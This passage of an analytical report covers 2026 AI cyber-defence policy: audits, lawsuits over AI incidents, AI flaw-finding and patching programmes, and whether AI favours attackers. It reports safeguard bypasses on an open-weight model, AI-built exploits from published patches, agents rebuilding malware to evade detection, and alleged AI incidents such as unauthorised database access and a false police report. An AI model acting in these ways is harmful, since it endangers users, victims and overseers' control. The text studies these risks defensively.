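The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and the board committees "will aim" to meet by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

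The accord's controls concern a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it might hack other systems. Mascellino's summary does not mention the theft of weights, so a company could receive a favourable audit under the accord even if its weights were easy to steal. The earlier voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 did include controls on insiders to protect unreleased weights, according to TechRadar's *AI companies voluntarily commit to better safety and transparency*.

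The quality of the audits will also depend on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules, but the concern is reasonable. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. None of the accord's dated commitments sets up anything similar for AI.

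### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed warning signs, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and refused to give investigators full details of the incidents.

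The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but could reach billions of dollars if it counted every misled user. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That reply doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading, though it may be a good argument for wider rules.

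Several nonprofit groups have brought a separate case under the same unfair competition law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Courts have yet to decide either case. If the misleading-statement claims succeed, public promises about security will carry more legal risk, and companies might keep them more carefully or make fewer of them.

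### Whether security rules should be mandatory

The main argument for mandatory rules is that a company doesn't bear the full cost of its poor security. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $500 million and everyone else $5 billion, and that a new control would reduce the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. The control is worth $10 million a year to the developer but $110 million to society as a whole. If it costs $40 million a year, a developer that considers only its own losses will not buy it.

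California makes a related argument that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. People harmed by a stolen model would be in the same position. They may never have dealt with the developer, so they could not have chosen a safer one or negotiated better terms. Lawsuits help less with theft than with an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because victims may never be able to trace the harm to the stolen weights.

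The weakest part of this argument is the size of the harm to others, which depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of open-weight ones, as in the case for SL5. This is a reason for rules that apply only to the most capable models. The thresholds in the EU and California roughly do this, although they rely on training computation, which is an imperfect measure of danger.

The cost of the highest security levels is a serious objection to requiring them. A common rule would at least keep a careful company from being at a disadvantage to careless domestic competitors, though not to foreign ones the rule doesn't cover.

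Detailed checklists risk directing money to the wrong defences. If a legislature had copied the existing data-centre standards into law, companies would have had to pay to inspect traffic at the network's edge while traffic between accelerators went unexamined. A general duty to provide "adequate" protection adapts better to new technology but is harder to enforce. As a compromise, the law could specify the attackers a company must withstand, let the company choose its defences, and require an outside team to test them.

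Publishing audit results in full could help attackers, since a thief could use a list of unrepaired weaknesses or the number of employees who can access the weights. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents for security reasons but requires them to keep the originals for five years. A regulator could similarly receive the complete audit in confidence and publish only its scope, the attackers it considered and the overall result. This would address the concern if the regulator can protect the reports, which would be an attractive target because together they would describe every leading developer's weaknesses.

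## AI as a tool for cyber defence

Defenders can use AI models to find and repair weaknesses in software, including the software that AI companies rely on to protect their models. Reports about this often conflate four separate tasks, although success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Finding a flaw means identifying code that an attacker might be able to abuse. Proving it means showing that the flaw is real, usually with an input that makes the program fail. Fixing it means changing the code to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. Detecting an intrusion means noticing that an attacker has got into a running system, whether or not anyone knows how.

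### From a suspicion to a patch

Suppose a program receives messages that begin with a number giving their length, and copies each message into a space of 64 bytes. An AI system that finds and fixes flaws might proceed as follows:

1. The model reads the code that handles outside input and notices that the program never checks the stated length.
2. It forms a hypothesis that a longer message would overwrite neighbouring memory.
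3. It writes a test that sends a 200-byte message, and runs the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops it at the first invalid use of memory. If the program stops there, the hypothesis was right. Otherwise the model revises it or moves on.
4. It writes a patch that rejects messages too long for the space.
5. The system rebuilds the program, repeats the failing test and runs the project's existing tests. It may also try fuzzing, which means feeding the program huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail.

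The failing test makes the first half of this process trustworthy. A language model can write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist, but a test that crashes the program shows that the flaw is real. Patches have no equally good test. A patch that rejected every message over 32 bytes would also prevent the crash, but the program would then refuse valid messages. The patch would still pass the project's tests if those used only short messages. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a commercial tool that works in roughly this way, therefore requires a person to approve each patch.

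### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The first large controlled test of such systems was the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, organised by DARPA, a US defence research agency. The organisers planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source programs, writing most of them by hand so that the models could not have seen them in training. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, and slow or inaccurate work lowered the score.

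The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent of all those planted, or 80 percent of those found), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the competition's data, counts 25 such flaws and 12 patches.

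DARPA gives the average cost per task as about $152. According to *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* by Trail of Bits, the team that came second, a task is any successful submission, such as a proof, a patch or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total and patched 43 planted flaws, which comes to about $8,300 per patched flaw. This overstates what one team would need, since seven teams were working on the same flaws, but it is closer to the cost of a repair than $152 is.

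Language models were responsible for only part of this success. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing tools on the same programs and found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs). The competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. Some of these could be triggered only by an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, which fuzzing's random changes almost never produce. A language model can work out the format from the code.

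The analysis gives most reason for caution about patching. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple coding agents a working proof of each flaw and asked them for patches. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Reviewers then read every patch that had passed the automatic checks and judged 20 of one agent's 53 patches (38 percent) and 26 of the other's 57 (46 percent) to be wrong. Some patches hid the crash and left its cause in place. Others closed only one of the routes to the flaw, or changed what the program did. For example, one patch made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

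The two agents' model fees came to $341. Checking the patches took two person-weeks, or about 45 minutes per patch. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but someone still has to check for them. Among the competition's own systems, about 84 percent of the winning team's patches were correct, compared with 23 percent for the least accurate system whose rate the analysis gives.

Reliability affected the ranking as much as skill did. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through, and another produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so they may be inclined to value the winner's reliability, but the record of which systems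 stopped supports their view.

The teams then turned to real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, with $1.4 million in further prizes as an incentive.

### Big Sleep, CodeMender and Aardvark

AI companies were building similar systems at the same time. Google announced the first 20 flaws found by its Big Sleep agent in August 2025. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to the US Congress, Meserole (2026) describes this as part of a steady trend. An AI system found and patched a flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024, and researchers at Berkeley found 15 unknown flaws with general-purpose models in spring 2025. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers with an interest in presenting its members' models as unsurprising, but the dates support the claim that today's abilities developed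 over several years.

Big Sleep looks for flaws, while CodeMender, which Google DeepMind presented in October 2025, repairs them. CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, and Google's researchers reviewed each one before submitting it. It can also rewrite code to rule out a class of flaws. For example, it added automatic bounds checks to part of an image library, so an undiscovered flaw of that kind would stop the program instead of letting an attacker take it over.

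OpenAI's agent Aardvark, from the same month, combined the steps by reading a project's code, trying to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, and proposing a patch. OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92 percent of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects. This figure is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms, because a tool that flagged every line would find 100 percent. Google's count of 72 fixes is also hard to interpret, because it leaves out the flaws CodeMender failed to repair.

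### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview greatly increased the scale of this work. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Partners in a programme called Project Glasswing used the restricted model for defensive work. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* describes some early finds. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system often used for firewalls, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

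The partners look for flaws mainly in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The programme began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

Anthropic says the partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Its own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). So far, more than 33,000 of all these flaws are rated high or critical severity. Anthropic bases the figures on a survey of some of the partners and thinks the true impact is at least five times as high. Outsiders can't check either number, and neither shows how many flaws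 the partners have fixed.

The open-source figures are more informative because Anthropic publishes several stages of the process. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them serious (high or critical severity). Security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of those rated serious and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real flaws and 1,094 (62.4 percent) were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, and 75 of those had patches.

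Since then, discovery has run far ahead of repair. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's public ledger:

| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Share of checked findings that were real | 91.4% | 94.2% |

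In these eight weeks, the ledger gained about 215 findings a day and one fix every three or four days. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, considers the result a staggering failure. That judgement is too harsh if it is based on comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, because nobody has checked most of the findings yet, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported.

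It is fairer to compare the 217 patched flaws with the 5,500 open-source flaws that Anthropic had verified by October, which puts the patched share at about 4 percent. Even this is probably too low, because VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and Anthropic notes that projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. If all 442 have been patched, the share is about 8 percent. The true share could be higher still, but the ledger contains no evidence that most of the verified flaws have been patched.

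The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) is more suspicious of the data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he accepts that the model finds many flaws, some of them dangerous, but objects that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company publishes a hash of each finding. Once it releases the details, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed them since. Until then, the hash can't show whether the flaw is real or serious.

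Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models. The Firefox comparison doesn't settle this, because both models in it came from Anthropic. Progress across the field has been fast. Anthropic reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Anthropic now offers vetted security teams its newer models with fewer safeguards, under the terms in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

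Of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced, attackers are known to have used two. The count alone doesn't show whether the others were of little use to attackers or whether defenders fixed them in time, as the project intended.

### What 45 reports meant for one project

The work after a flaw is discovered often falls to volunteers. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need time to write patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic also has a backlog. By October it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws.

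Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* offers projects free scans and sends them the model's reports without reviewing them first, so the maintainers do the checking instead of Anthropic. Projects have to sign up, and Anthropic intends the service for those that already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

One of the first to join was curl, a program for transferring data that many other products include. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what happened when 45 reported vulnerabilities arrived in one email on 5 November. The maintainers judged them as follows:

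| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security impact | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only one report was completely wrong, and applying its proposed patch would have given curl the vulnerability that the report described.

Whether this is a good result depends on what counts as a true finding. The model identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91 percent, almost the same as the 90.6 percent in Anthropic's May figures, but 11 percent of the cases were real vulnerabilities. The project had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. The model had rated all but one of the reports as low severity, so it did not exaggerate the danger much. Curl's code has also had years of expert scrutiny, and a neglected project might well have worse flaws.

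Stenberg, who leads curl, found the reports far too long. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. Most of the bugs were theoretical ones that no user had run into. Even so, the team dealt with all but eleven of them within two weeks. Stenberg wonders whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remain this trivial, because each one takes attention away from problems that users do have.

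Organisations can patch flaws faster when their own programmers maintain the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteers and a disclosure process.

Money could help the volunteers, depending on what it buys. Anthropic has donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a further $35 million in credits for using Claude, partly for patching. Credits pay for more findings and draft patches, but not for a volunteer to take a day off work to review what the model has written. That review is needed for safety, because work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode, cited by The Hacker News, shows that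 AI-written patches can introduce new security risks.

### Detecting intrusions

There is much less evidence on how well AI detects intrusions than on how well it finds flaws. Security teams receive far more alerts than they can read, from programs that watch for odd logins, unusual traffic and changed files. Meserole expects AI agents to help, especially at organisations with few security staff, by analysing these alerts, ranking the most urgent threats and writing new detection rules. The testimony includes no measurements of how well agents perform these tasks.

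Most figures on AI tools for cyber defence come from companies that sell them. In 2024, Microsoft's researchers reported that organisations which had adopted its AI assistant for security teams resolved incidents about 30 percent faster. They compared real organisations rather than assigning the tool at random, and acknowledged that other differences might explain part of the improvement. An organisation that buys a new tool may also be hiring staff or reorganising its work. The time taken to resolve incidents also doesn't show whether detection improved, because it excludes intrusions that nobody noticed.

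Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single case chosen by the model's developer, so it can't show how often the model misses fraud or delays legitimate payments.

A model's performance is harder to measure in detecting intrusions than in finding software flaws. A model can check a suspected flaw within minutes by running a test to see if the program crashes, but it has no comparable test for whether an alert is harmless, and a mistake may be discovered only months later. An assistant that closes 950 of 1,000 alerts saves its users a lot of work, but if one of those alerts came from a real intrusion, the team is less likely to find it than if the alert had stayed open.

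To measure detection fairly, testers could randomly assign the AI tool to some teams of defenders and not others, then carry out known attacks on a working network without warning them. They would record how many attacks each team noticed, how long it took, and how many false alarms it pursued. They would also need to record whether anyone acted on the alerts, because better detection alone might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs weeks before it happened.

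### A flaw in a device nobody updates

A patch protects users only once they have installed it. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give people time to update. Many devices never receive the update.

The AI model Mythos Preview discovered a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and showed it could be exploited by building an attack that forges certificates. A criminal could have used the attack to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to the victim's device. The library's developers have since patched the flaw.

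A ten-year-old security camera may still contain the old version of a library that an AI system has helped fix. The manufacturer would have to build the new version into the camera's firmware, test it and publish it, and the owner would then have to install it. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the camera remains vulnerable even though the library has been fixed.

A patch may leave owners who don't install it worse off, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see roughly where the flaw was. Suppose a million devices have a flaw, and attackers have a 10 percent chance of discovering it within a year on their own but a 90 percent chance once a patch is out. Without a patch, an average of 100,000 devices will be exposed to an informed attacker. If 70 percent of owners install the patch, the remaining 300,000 devices face a 90 percent risk, so an average of 270,000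 will be exposed. Under these assumptions, finding and patching the flaw reduces total exposure only if at least 89 percent of owners update.

The result changes if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. With a 50 percent chance of independent discovery, the patch is worthwhile once about 45 percent of owners install it. The rising number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger suggests independent discovery is becoming more common. VulnCheck takes them as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Keeping quiet about a flaw is therefore a poor way to protect old devices, even though publishing the patch does not directly help them.

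The camera's owner needs a defence that doesn't depend on a patch. A firewall that blocks strangers from connecting to the camera would stop many attacks, but not one that uses forged certificates, because in that case the camera opens the connection and a false server answers. To stop that attack, the owner would also have to restrict the camera to a separate network with no route to the internet, or replace it.

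## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

A model that finds software flaws can help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, so its effect on security depends on which side gains more. Scholars of war call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. A technology favours attackers if it lowers this ratio.

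### What to measure

The same ratio, the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, can describe computer security. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year to protect a system and an attacker must spend $20,000 to break in, a ratio of 0.2. If AI cuts these costs to $50,000 and $2,000, the ratio falls to 0.04, so attackers have gained even though defence has also become cheaper.

Researchers can measure part of the attacker's cost in a laboratory, such as the computing needed to build one working attack. The defender's cost is harder to measure, because a company's security budget doesn't show how much protection it bought. Researchers could count successful intrusions instead, but victims overlook some and conceal others. Financial losses are the closest measure of actual harm, but one huge theft can dominate a year's total. Most figures published in 2026 are counts of attempts or reported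 incidents. Cheaper attacks increase the number of attempts, even if a smaller share succeeds.

### More investment on both sides

AI lets attackers and defenders do more of what they already do. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance between them changes when both invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, increases in investment by both sides favour the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

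A small example shows why this can happen with software. Suppose each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. The probability of this is *p*(1 − *p*) for a single flaw, so with 10 flaws the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

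| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance with 10 flaws | Attacker's chance with 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 63% |

If a piece of software has 10 flaws, better tools for finding them help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. If it has 1,000 flaws, the defender has to find nearly all of them before its position improves noticeably. Firefox, which had 271 fixes in a single release, is probably closer to the 1,000-flaw case.

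The example also assumes that the defender fixes flaws instantly. If the defender finds 99 percent of the 10 flaws but fixes only half of those it finds, the attacker's chance rises from 9.5 percent to 99.9 percent. A shortage of people to write and check patches can therefore cancel the benefit of finding more flaws.

### The case for defenders

Firefox's developer makes part of the optimistic case in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, which argues that the supply of flaws is finite. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

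1. Defenders get the strongest models first.
2. Flaws are finite, and every fix removes one.
3. Fixes reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws.
4. Defenders can pay for at least as much AI as attackers.
5. Therefore, defenders gain in the end.

### The defenders' head start

Criminals can download an open-weight model and use it without a provider monitoring them. The defenders' head start therefore lasts at most until such a model catches up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines several tests of hacking ability into one score. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and below Claude Mythos Preview (165), also from April. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a lag of six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in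 *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that slightly older open models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag depends on the task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the flaw-finding test CyberGym but trailed both on a test of building working exploits. Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 risky enough to hold back its weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

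Those safeguards were weak. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time in tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI also used the model to build attacks and met no refusals. Attackers can shorten the lag further by jailbreaking a closed model, and a thief who stole an unreleased model's weights would have no lag.

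In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with Western intelligence agencies that these abilities can no longer be confined to well-meaning users. A head start is still useful, since defenders can fix a lot in six months. But only those with access to the restricted models benefit directly, and most of the verified open-source flaws are still unpatched. Open models also help defenders, who can use them to examine their own software without joining an approved programme.

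### New code, old equipment and people

The supply of flaws is finite only if nobody writes new code. Suppose programmers introduce 100 flaws a month and defenders remove 20 percent of the existing flaws each month. The total settles at 500, where additions and removals are equal. If AI doubles both rates, the total stays at 500. To reduce the total, defenders have to speed up removal more than programmers speed up writing code, or prevent flaws from being introduced.

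Checking code before release is particularly valuable because attackers have not seen it yet and users don't have to install a fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) also recommends rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors. With AI, following this long-standing advice could take much less work.

Much old equipment will never receive the new code. Factory controllers and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows, or firmware that only the manufacturer can change. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), blames years of underinvestment. "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap," he said, as Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review*.

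Attacks on people do not need a software flaw. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 relied mainly on device code phishing. It used AI to register domains, set up servers, send the emails and watch for victims who responded. The group also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to pages that tried to install malware. A fully patched laptop would not have protected a guest who followed the instructions on those pages.

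### A 195-day window

The value of a defender's head start depends on how quickly people install patches. Suppose a defender's model finds a flaw on day 0, the patch comes out on day 30, and the number of unpatched machines halves every 60 days after that. If attackers' models are six and a half months behind, they could find the flaw unaided on about day 195. By then, 165 days, or 2.75 half-lives, would have passed since the patch, so 2^(−2.75), or about 15 percent, of the machines would still be exposed.

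The calculation depends on attackers having to find the flaw themselves. A published patch reveals where the flaw was, so they no longer have to search for it. If they need two days to turn the patch into a working attack, they are ready on day 32, when 98 percent of machines are still exposed.

The average exposure per machine, counted from the day attackers are ready, measures the difference over time. With a half-life of 60 days, it equals the share still exposed multiplied by 60/ln 2, or about 87 days:

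| Attackers ready on | Half-life of unpatched machines | Share still exposed | Average exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 195, after a lag of 6.5 months | 60 days | 15% | 13 days |
| Day 120, after a lag of 4 months | 60 days | 35% | 31 days |
| Day 32, from the patch | 60 days | 98% | 85 days |
| Day 32, from the patch | 7 days | 82% | 8 days |

Average exposure is more than six times as long when attackers start from the patch as when they have to find the flaw themselves. But if the number of unpatched machines halves every week instead of every 60 days, average exposure falls to 8 days, which is less than when defenders have the full head start but updates are slow. Installing patches faster can therefore reduce exposure more than a longer lead in AI.

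These figures assume that every machine eventually gets the patch. If a tenth never get it, about 23 percent of machines, rather than 15 percent, remain exposed on day 195, and that tenth stays exposed until someone replaces or isolates those machines.

### How quickly AI turns a patch into an attack

It is realistic to assume that an attacker using AI can turn a published security fix into a working exploit within two days. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet shipped to users. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, the model built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. It did so within 48 hours each time, and within 12 in one case, at a cost of about $1,000 per version.

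The cost excludes much of the preparation, since the team spent over $100,000 on all its Firefox research. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The team spent about as much trying to attack Chrome in the same way, but failed. The team makes no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance.

Xiao and colleagues had already tested Claude Mythos Preview on 18 older patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in less than an hour. Fixes appeared in the source code a median of 19 days before they were released to users. If the fix in the example became public 19 days before its release, attackers could be ready on day 13, and users would have no update to install for the next 17 days.

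Keeping source code secret is only a partial defence. Mythos Preview was given 21 patches for the core of Windows, without the source code, and built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, each costing about $2,000 in computing. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but the model triggered 13 of those. Attackers took longer in the past, when expertise was scarce. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

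An exploit is only one part of a real attack. A criminal also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues ran the JavaScript engine outside the browser, and the Windows attacks work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine.

### Why defenders can't automate as freely

Large companies and governments can outspend most criminals on AI, but small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government often can't. Meserole points out that skilled attackers may not have thought these operators worth the effort, and that this will probably change as AI automates more of the work.

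More money would not remove all of defenders' disadvantages. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that an attacker's AI gets clear feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't. A defender's AI often gets no comparable feedback, and it acts on systems that people depend on. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down a business as effectively as an attack, so a person has to approve each action.

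Chismon's argument is convincing when defenders are responding to intrusions or changing live networks. It applies much less when they are looking for flaws in source code, because they can work on a copy and run the same tests as the attacker.

The Russian group GTG-20006 had built the kind of feedback loop Chismon describes. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it, then prepared the new version for use. Previously, every new detection forced attackers to spend time and money on new tools. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond.

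Anthropic does not report how often the loop ran or how long a rebuild took, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Rebuilding the malware mainly defeats products that recognise particular files. It does not hide what the intruder does next, such as exporting a whole mailbox or registering a new device to a victim's account. A company that watches for those actions could still detect the group, although someone would have to investigate the alerts.

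### The attacks of autumn 2026

For months after Mythos Preview was released, public evidence of harm fell short of the warnings. In April 2026, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency saw no sign that anyone was misusing such abilities (*Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*, 2026). As late as 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

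Then, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining agent programs designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but the agent programs were also spreading, so the model may not have been the main cause.

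Artex, the agent program receiving the most attention, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. These reports show who has such tools, but not how often attacks using them succeed.

The NCSC's explanation is more encouraging than its headline, because none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new and the agency thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The agent programs are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier. So AI does not yet seem to have made the standard defences obsolete for a well-run organisation. But the overall balance depends on how secure organisations actually are, and attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed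 for years.

Attackers may also soon have better models. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which contained no planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency advises exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours.

### The "limited window" and the sceptics

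On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, published an open letter calling for collective action on cyber defence. The signatories warned, "We have a limited window" (Welch, 2026, *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action*). They expected AI-enabled attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months (Thorp-Lancaster, 2026, *More than 100 companies sign open letter sounding alarm on AI cybersecurity*).

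The NCSC's November findings support the prediction that attacks would become more widespread, but offer less support for the prediction that they would become more "sophisticated", since the agency found that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they stand to gain if customers take the warning seriously. A month later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview had reached attackers, which would mean that part of the window had already closed.

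Sceptics have good reason to distrust predictions of catastrophe. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Computer Weekly that there had been a lot of hype in the past about ever greater disasters. Attackers are known to have used very few of the flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. But the models' abilities are harder to dismiss as marketing. Epoch AI used about fifteen sets of tests to examine whether the claims about Mythos were exaggerated, and concluded that the model was a major advance in building exploits. Martin worries most that powerful tools are becoming available to new attackers.

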